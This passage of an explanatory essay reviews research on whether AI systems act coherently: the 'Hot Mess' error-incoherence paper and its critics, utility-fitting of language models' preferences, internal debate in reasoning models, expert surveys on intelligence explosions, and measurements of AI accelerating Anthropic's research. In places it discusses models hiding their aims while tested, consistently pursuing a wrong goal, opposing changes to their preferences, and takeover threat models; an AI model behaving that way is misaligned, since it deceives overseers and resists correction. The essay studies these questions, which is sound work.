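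In this experiment, unlike the others, the networks always output their most probable next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one problem.

### Averaging over attempts

Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence to about 0.11.

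An AI that could run many copies of itself could therefore poll them before a decision, which would remove most of its inconsistency but none of its systematic error. It couldn't do this at every step, because some actions can't be undone. If one attempt deletes a file and nine others ask permission first, the ten attempts can't be averaged after the deletion.

### The main objection

Critics of the paper object mainly that error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while a model improves in every respect. Consider two models:

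| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Model B has one twentieth of Model A's squared bias and less than half its variance, yet by this measure it is far more incoherent. If a job has ten steps, the error is the chance of failing any one step, and one failure ruins the job, then Model A finishes about 3% of the time (0.7^10) and Model B about 60% (0.95^10). Model B would therefore be the greater concern if either model had a harmful project that took ten steps, because it would be more likely to finish.

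*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection with a more extreme example. Its author imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as extremely coherent.

The objection is correct that the ratio describes the kind of errors that remain, but not how many there are or how much harm they do. Hägele and colleagues chose it for that reason, to separate the type of error from the rate of error. The dispute is over what they inferred. In a blog post about the paper, they call their results a piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power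 plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Other objections and a defence

The critic also distinguishes bias caused by inability from bias caused by a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the toy experiment missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were misaligned. If much of the bias in small models comes from inability, the rapid fall in bias as models grow is poor evidence that larger models are less likely to have bad goals. This seems right, and it applies to the other tasks too, because a model that always fails a programming test probably lacks the skill to pass it.

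Another objection is that the experiments can't detect a model that hides its aims. Such a model might give friendly answers, with some ordinary mistakes, for as long as anyone was testing it.

One commenter noted that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses its moves at random, so a measure based on its moves would count it as incoherent. This is less of a problem for the experiments, where every scored task had a fixed right answer, than for any attempt to extend the measure to open-ended behaviour.

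Another commenter thought the finding about length was trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But a model can make more mistakes without variance accounting for a larger share of its error. If a model failed every hard task in the same way each time, its error would rise and its error-incoherence would fall to 0.

The critic objected less to the finding on length than to the claims about size. According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but the critic reads most of the experiments as showing no change or an improvement with size. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

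In the comments, a defender of the paper made an argument that the paper mostly lacks. A very capable AI with the wrong goal would know the best way to pursue it, so its failures should be consistent. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, and did so reliably. If bias falls faster than variance as models improve, that counts slightly against this picture. The defender considered the paper extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be confused more often than it schemes.

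Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that a language model isn't an optimiser (a system that reliably steers towards a goal) unless training makes it one, and that optimisers of a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems of this kind. The critic answered with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to argue that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are spending heavily on training AI to complete long tasks. This reply defeats the argument from rarity, but it leaves open the weaker claim that it takes a lot of effort to make a system pursue a goal reliably.

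### What the researchers conceded

One of the researchers replied under the post, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The researcher suggested a more exact name, something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The experiments hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one long attempt are related.

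The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Both versions draw the conclusion that critics disliked most, predicting that AIs will occasionally cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The paper lists other limits. Its experiments didn't test why error-incoherence rises. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, which rules out most open-ended goals. When models answered safety questions in their own words, the team could measure only how much the answers varied.

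Their most important caveat concerns the goal of training. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and the goal that training rewarded, and the gap between that goal and what people wanted. The second gap was negligible in their tasks, but where developers reward the wrong thing, greater capability won't close it. Suppose a badly specified goal contributes a fixed 0.01 to the error, no other bias remains, and variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01 to 0.0025 over three generations of models. Error-incoherence then falls from 0.80 to 0.50 to 0.20. By the third generation, four fifths of the remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong goal, which is the outcome the critics fear.

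### Whether preferences form a consistent order

A model's choices can vary from one attempt to the next and still reflect consistent preferences on average. For example, a model that chooses apples over pears seven times out of ten, and pears over plums just as often, could still have a stable ranking of the three.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model saw two events at a time and had to reply with only "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the events and combined the results.

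They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one utility function. To allow for varying answers, they gave each event a bell curve of possible utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses event x over event y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

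The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and circular preferences were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three events formed a circle. A model that chose by flipping a coin would produce circles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. This is quite strong evidence that the inconsistency behind the money pump decreases with scale.

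Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The researchers asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap shrank as models improved, even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, as when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its possible candidates.

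A model's choices may not match its stated preferences, so the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so in just over 60% of cases. That is well above the rate for smaller models, but in the remaining cases the fitted utilities didn't predict the model's choice.

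Larger models' utilities were also more alike, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train on overlapping data. The similarity hints that a successor might share many of its predecessor's preferences without anyone arranging it. As with copies, though, similar preferences don't guarantee cooperation.

### Whether the preferences survive rewording

If a model's preferences changed whenever someone phrased the question differently, the fitted utilities would reflect the wording of the questions rather than the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether this happens with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, and replaced the answer labels "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

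These checks are stronger evidence that the broad ranking is consistent than that individual choices are. Across hundreds of events, from very good to very bad, two rankings can correlate strongly even if many close comparisons come out differently. A model might choose curing a child over owning a parrot in every language, but choose differently between two kinds of pet depending on the language. The checks also covered only two models, both from one company. Performance on ordinary test questions can be more sensitive to wording. Hägele and colleagues cite a study by Romanou and colleagues in which rewording questions without changing their meaning lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%.

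The order of the options also affected some answers. When the comparison was close, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever event was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They support this by showing that the utility function predicts other choices better when these cases are treated as 50–50.

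But a 50–50 split could also come from a preferential gap, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The question can't distinguish a gap from indifference because it allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for complete preferences than for the absence of circular ones.

### When values conflict

Some of the comparisons set values against each other, such as preventing the permanent deletion of an OpenAI model and saving a child from a terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues used many such choices to calculate exchange rates between different goods. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If someone asks the model directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

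The usual tests of coherence miss this kind of conflict. A model's trade-offs can fit a utility function very well and still contradict one of its stated principles. An AI with consistent preferences might therefore appear to have one set of values when people ask for its opinion and another when they watch what it chooses.

The experiments also found a possible conflict over time. The researchers had models choose between 1,000 dollars now and a different sum 1 to 60 months later. Larger models' valuations of delayed money followed a hyperbolic curve more closely, as people's do. On such a curve, value falls steeply over the first few months and more slowly afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that this curve gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it can also make an agent reverse its own plans.

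Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum due in n months by 1 + 0.1n. Offered 1,000 dollars now or 1,150 dollars in two months, it takes the 1,000, because 1,150 ÷ 1.2 is only 958. Offered the same two sums in 12 and 14 months, it prefers the 1,150, because 1,150 ÷ 2.4 is 479 and 1,000 ÷ 2.2 is 455. If it still uses the same curve a year later, it will change its mind and take the 1,000. An AI like this would have to plan against its own future self, as Hortense did over her Tuesday surgery. The curve implies this reversal, but the experiment didn't follow any model through one.

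Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed, especially their strong preferences, as the argument for goal preservation predicts. But the researchers only asked the models about such changes and didn't try to make them, and they say the results don't show that today's models resist being changed.

When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. The team picked this example because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical. The switching might reflect a conflict between staying in operation and deferring to people, or the model might have no settled view. Repeated answers can't show which explanation is right. Even a system with one goal can waver, as the simulated robot in Howard's *The Irrational Machine* (2025) does between two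 equally good routes.

### Competing voices in a model's reasoning

Experiments suggesting that reasoning models hold internal debates are relevant to whether the parts of a system conflict. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim and colleagues collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from four ordinary models. They used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count how often the reasoning contained features of a conversation.

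After adjusting for text length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's text included questions followed by their answers about 35 percentage points more often than text from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base. It included changes of perspective 21 points more often. They also found open conflict between viewpoints 29 points more often in QwQ-32B's text than in its ordinary counterpart's. These features were more common on harder problems.

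To test whether the conversation helped, the team found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They made this pattern stronger or weaker while the model tried 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 (one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

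This is better evidence than the counts because the researchers intervened and saw the result change, but it is less clear that conflict produced the gain. The intervention also made the model check its results much more often, which would help even without debate. In the team's statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for roughly a fifth of the gain, and the rest is unexplained. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped only about 4 points more than strengthening unrelated ones.

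In another experiment, the team rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and for following a set format. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58%, and conflicts between perspectives became more common. Attempts to reconcile the perspectives hardly increased, which the researchers take to mean that the approaches competed rather than combined. Changes of perspective increased until about round 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. The early growth in debate is therefore not a reason to expect it to keep growing as models improve.

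The "voices" also shared a goal. One might propose using negative numbers while another doubted that the puzzle had a solution, but both were trying to solve it. The voices also may not correspond to separate parts of the network, since Gemini identified them from the text. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a model contains something like a group or is one mind imagining a conversation.

Reconsidering an answer during one attempt doesn't necessarily make a model's separate attempts agree. Hägele and colleagues counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, a word that often marks a change of direction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU more frequent use of the word went with less consistent errors.

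### How the results fit together

One model could produce all of these results. For example, a coding agent might, when asked, nearly always prefer working software to a quick finish, so its preferences would look consistent. On a hard bug, the same agent might try a different fix each time and succeed in half of its attempts, so its error-incoherence would be high. Within each attempt, its reasoning might also read like a debate about where the bug is.

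The methods also account for some of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers before looking for a ranking, much as Hägele and colleagues averaged answers to reduce variance. So *Utility Engineering* describes a model's average preferences after removing much of the inconsistency that *The Hot Mess of AI* set out to measure. For example, a model that chose the same event in seven of ten attempts would have a clear average preference but go against it in the other three.

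Task length matters too. A reply of "A" or "B" is about as short as an answer can be, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors were most consistent when models reasoned least. The two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than they appear to, because they used almost entirely different kinds of task.

To take over, an AI would need to act on the same preferences through a very long series of actions. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step towards testing this by inserting their questions into long records of software work. Seven sampled preferences barely changed across ten points in those records, but the models only read about the work and didn't do it. The models in both projects are also more than a year old, and newer ones might behave differently. A closer test would have an agent work for days on a real project, with chances to trade one of its values against another, and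 repeat the whole project many times.

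## What surveys show

Thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about how fast AI might progress. There is much less survey data on whether a superintelligent AI would act without internal conflict, and the survey that critics of this claim have relied on had eleven judges.

### Sixty entities ranked by intelligence and coherence

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein wanted to know whether more intelligent things are also more coherent. Neither quality had an agreed measure, so he relied on the judgement of 14 people he knew. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and they had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people each made a list, of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One person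 both made a list and sorted.)

The first group had to judge only what an entity could do, not how well it used its capabilities. The second group got one question in three wordings: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining "hot mess". Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the judges his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order for each of them, and had each judge rank only one of the two qualities.

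He then averaged the rankings. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or AI models. The correlation looks strong on his charts for creatures and AI models, and moderate for organisations. AI models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. He called the exercise a pilot and its results suggestive.

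### What the judges may have been ranking

The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein says the trend is larger than the error bars, but he suspects that people read the question in different ways. The question does combine several senses of internal conflict. Judges might picture departments fighting each other when they think of a government, but two answers to one question when they think of a language model.

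Some judges may have just ranked entities by how easy they are to describe. For example, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. A commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. The tree would never pull the lever, however dry it got, but a rat might learn to. The tree's behaviour is easier to summarise, but the rat is better at getting what it needs, and that ability is what matters in arguments about dangerous AI.

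The list of organisations is also limited to those people have heard of. Suppose half of all companies are clever, half of the clever ones and half of the others are coherent, and companies that are neither go bankrupt before they become known. Among the companies people can name, all of those that aren't clever would be coherent, but only half of the clever ones would be. Cleverness would then seem to go with incoherence, even though the two are unrelated across all companies.

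Sohl-Dickstein took his results to suggest that a superhuman AI pursuing the wrong goal is unlikely, but this doesn't follow even if his judges were right about coherence. They ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey. People are less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill amoebas when they clean a drain with bleach. Rankings also can't settle whether capability grows faster than coherence falls, because they show which of two entities is more capable but not by how much.

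Developers also have a reason to make AI more coherent, since a clever but scattered AI does poor work. Similarly, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that animals may be more coherent than AI models because evolution preserves extra intelligence only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. He proposed treating a joint rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign. Detecting such a rise requires measurements rather than opinions, and Hägele and colleagues later tried to provide those measurements.

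### Direct questions about an intelligence explosion

The longest series of survey answers on the singularity claim comes from people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Earlier editions had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Katja Grace, who argued both for and against strong pressure towards coherence, leads the series.

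In the 2023 edition, AI Impacts divided three questions about an intelligence explosion among the participants, so each question has only a few hundred answers. One of them sets out an argument. If AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Participants said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Another question was about explosive progress after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives these median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets:

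| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive progress 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress 30 years after it | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the first survey thought it possible but improbable that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent therefore took the possibility of a rapid intelligence explosion seriously but didn't expect one.

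The medians didn't move between 2016 and 2023, which is odd because language models went from a curiosity to products with millions of users in that time. Perhaps researchers thought better models were weak evidence about whether the feedback loop would run away. But people also tend to answer 20%, 80% or "about even" when they have no firm view.

The questions about what follows high-level machine intelligence may also miss the intelligence explosion that people worry about. An AI could automate AI research long before it could do every other task, such as plumbing or surgery. A respondent who expected an explosion to start then and be over by the time machines could do everything might reasonably give a low probability to another explosion two years later.

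### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a question can move the answers by decades. In the survey's 2024 edition, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. High-level machine intelligence would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it could presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

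Rewording a question doesn't always change the answers this much. Researchers gave an average chance of 18.3% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average across three versions of the question was 18.2%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The answers on extinction support her view of the methods for that question, but not for the questions about dates.

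Survey answers can also change meaning when other people report them. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that 53% of respondents in 2023 thought an explosion at least 50% likely. Only 299 people judged the argument, and the middle answer they could choose covered 41% to 60%. They were also judging what would follow *if* AI did nearly all research, not whether it would. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* turned a median guess about extinction or lasting loss of power into one about extinction alone, though it quotes the researchers' warning that such predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

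The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, had a similar problem. It asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction for 2030 was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the report after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can differ greatly, because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

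Survey answers about recursive self-improvement are especially sensitive to how the term is defined. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself recursively. Another 21.4% expected this within two years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The survey's definition required only that human involvement be reduced. Read broadly, it could include a coding assistant that its makers use to build the next model, even though the process would stop without them.

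Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of respondents in the same survey thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough. At least about a sixth of respondents must therefore believe both this and that AI can improve itself now or will within two years. They may expect self-improvement to slow down, or expect AI to make the breakthrough.

### Who answers

Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In one of the earliest expert surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that specialists in building general intelligence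 may be inclined to expect it early. However, the broader AI Impacts surveys, which gave dates around 2060 in 2016 and 2022, have since moved into Müller and Bostrom's range. This is a reason not to dismiss a group's forecast just because its members chose to work on the subject, though it doesn't show that the enthusiasts were right.

For the 2024 edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at such venues. The survey is therefore most likely to miss the people who have seen the most of AI doing AI research.

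Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

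That figure counts people who called automated AI research a top risk, not people who forecast an explosion. In 18 interviews, people worried that automated research would amplify all the other risks of AI, and fast progress would be enough for that. In 16 interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have both raised such doubts and called automated AI research a top risk. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

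Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, people inside the companies said they had watched confident objections fail year after year. Other interviewees pointed out that believers tend to join those companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. The two groups may therefore be biased in opposite directions, and the interviews can't show which bias is larger.

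Field and colleagues found seven of their interviewees through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample wasn't random. One researcher developed the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts, which is reason for some caution about the exact counts. Two smaller studies focused on what might slow progress. Owen interviewed eight researchers about which research tasks AI would take over and when, and Leibowich and colleagues asked five to imagine that AI had automated all of AI research.

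### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. In 2024, respondents gave it the same chance of arriving within 18 years, rather than the 37 that remained under the 2016 forecast.

One group's forecast moved later, however. In 2019, a team surveying researchers also put the question again to some people from the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these respondents' combined date for human-level AI went from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change could be chance. They also moved several forecasts for nearer milestones earlier. Evidently, a researcher can be surprised by how quickly AI masters particular tasks and still not expect human-level AI any sooner.

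A changed forecast isn't necessarily a wrong one, so a proper test needs predictions that people can check within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, which measures, in hours of skilled human work, the length of software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2028. The public expected 3 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2037.

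The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so some of them may have answered without knowing about it.

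Experts may have been too cautious about benchmarks without having underestimated the chance of an intelligence explosion. An AI might pass a programming test three years earlier than they expected and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. The surveys show that experts disagree widely and that few rule an explosion out, but even unanimous agreement wouldn't establish whether r is above 1.

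## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

If the feedback loop has started, AI should be making its developers faster and doing a growing share of their work, and new models should be improving more quickly than old ones did. Researchers have tried to measure all three effects. The third is the most direct sign of the loop, but outsiders had very little of the data needed to measure it until late 2026.

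### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI tools were allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

AI increased the programmers' working time by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning a 38% cut.

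METR examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects, and concluded that the experiment's design was probably not the main cause. The models tested are now long out of date, and so is the 19% figure. But the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured still matters, because so much of the later evidence is self-reported. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, which reproduces the trial's abstract, makes the same point about users' opinions of their own productivity.

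In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. METR had expected speed to increase more than value because, for example, a programmer might use AI to quickly build a tool that wasn't worth building before. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The trial also covered March 2025, but it studied a different group, so both results could be right. However, METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents said.

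### What the companies report

Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, according to a company figure that Salvaggio quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared software. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research from another of Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A simple version of the conversion treats research output as the square root of the product of coding and all other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If coding rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa concluded that under standard economic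 assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

This holds only if each line of code is as good as before and the code is no more long-winded. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold rise is equivalent to a 2.7-fold rise, and research output in the simple version grows only 1.6 times. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

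Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this literally to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

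Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's role in the company's AI R&D, rather than asking people how productive they feel. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

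The index measures how much work AI does, so it could rise a lot while research speeds up only a little. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, AI now does that part instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. Research would then take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller because people need time to check its output. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

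Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this forecast with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was, and the comparison with apple-picking robots gives reason to doubt that.

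OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is a target, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up AI research today.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that nobody can tell how much this speeds it up. Leading companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's own ideas. The last of these would be especially useful to know, because coming up with good ideas is the hardest part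 of the work, and an AI that only writes code faster could leave its makers waiting for them. RAND also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In an earlier review, published in May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a staff survey that METR considered weak because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

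METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use, which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

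The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
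| Anthropic, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR judges overall that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

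The second row of the table matters more than the confidence interval, because the interval assumes that METR made the right choices in analysing the data, including its choice of when the faster growth began. Anthropic fitted similar trends after it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimated that growth was 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

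METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, which would favour the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, making a comparison with their models misleading, which would favour the higher figure.

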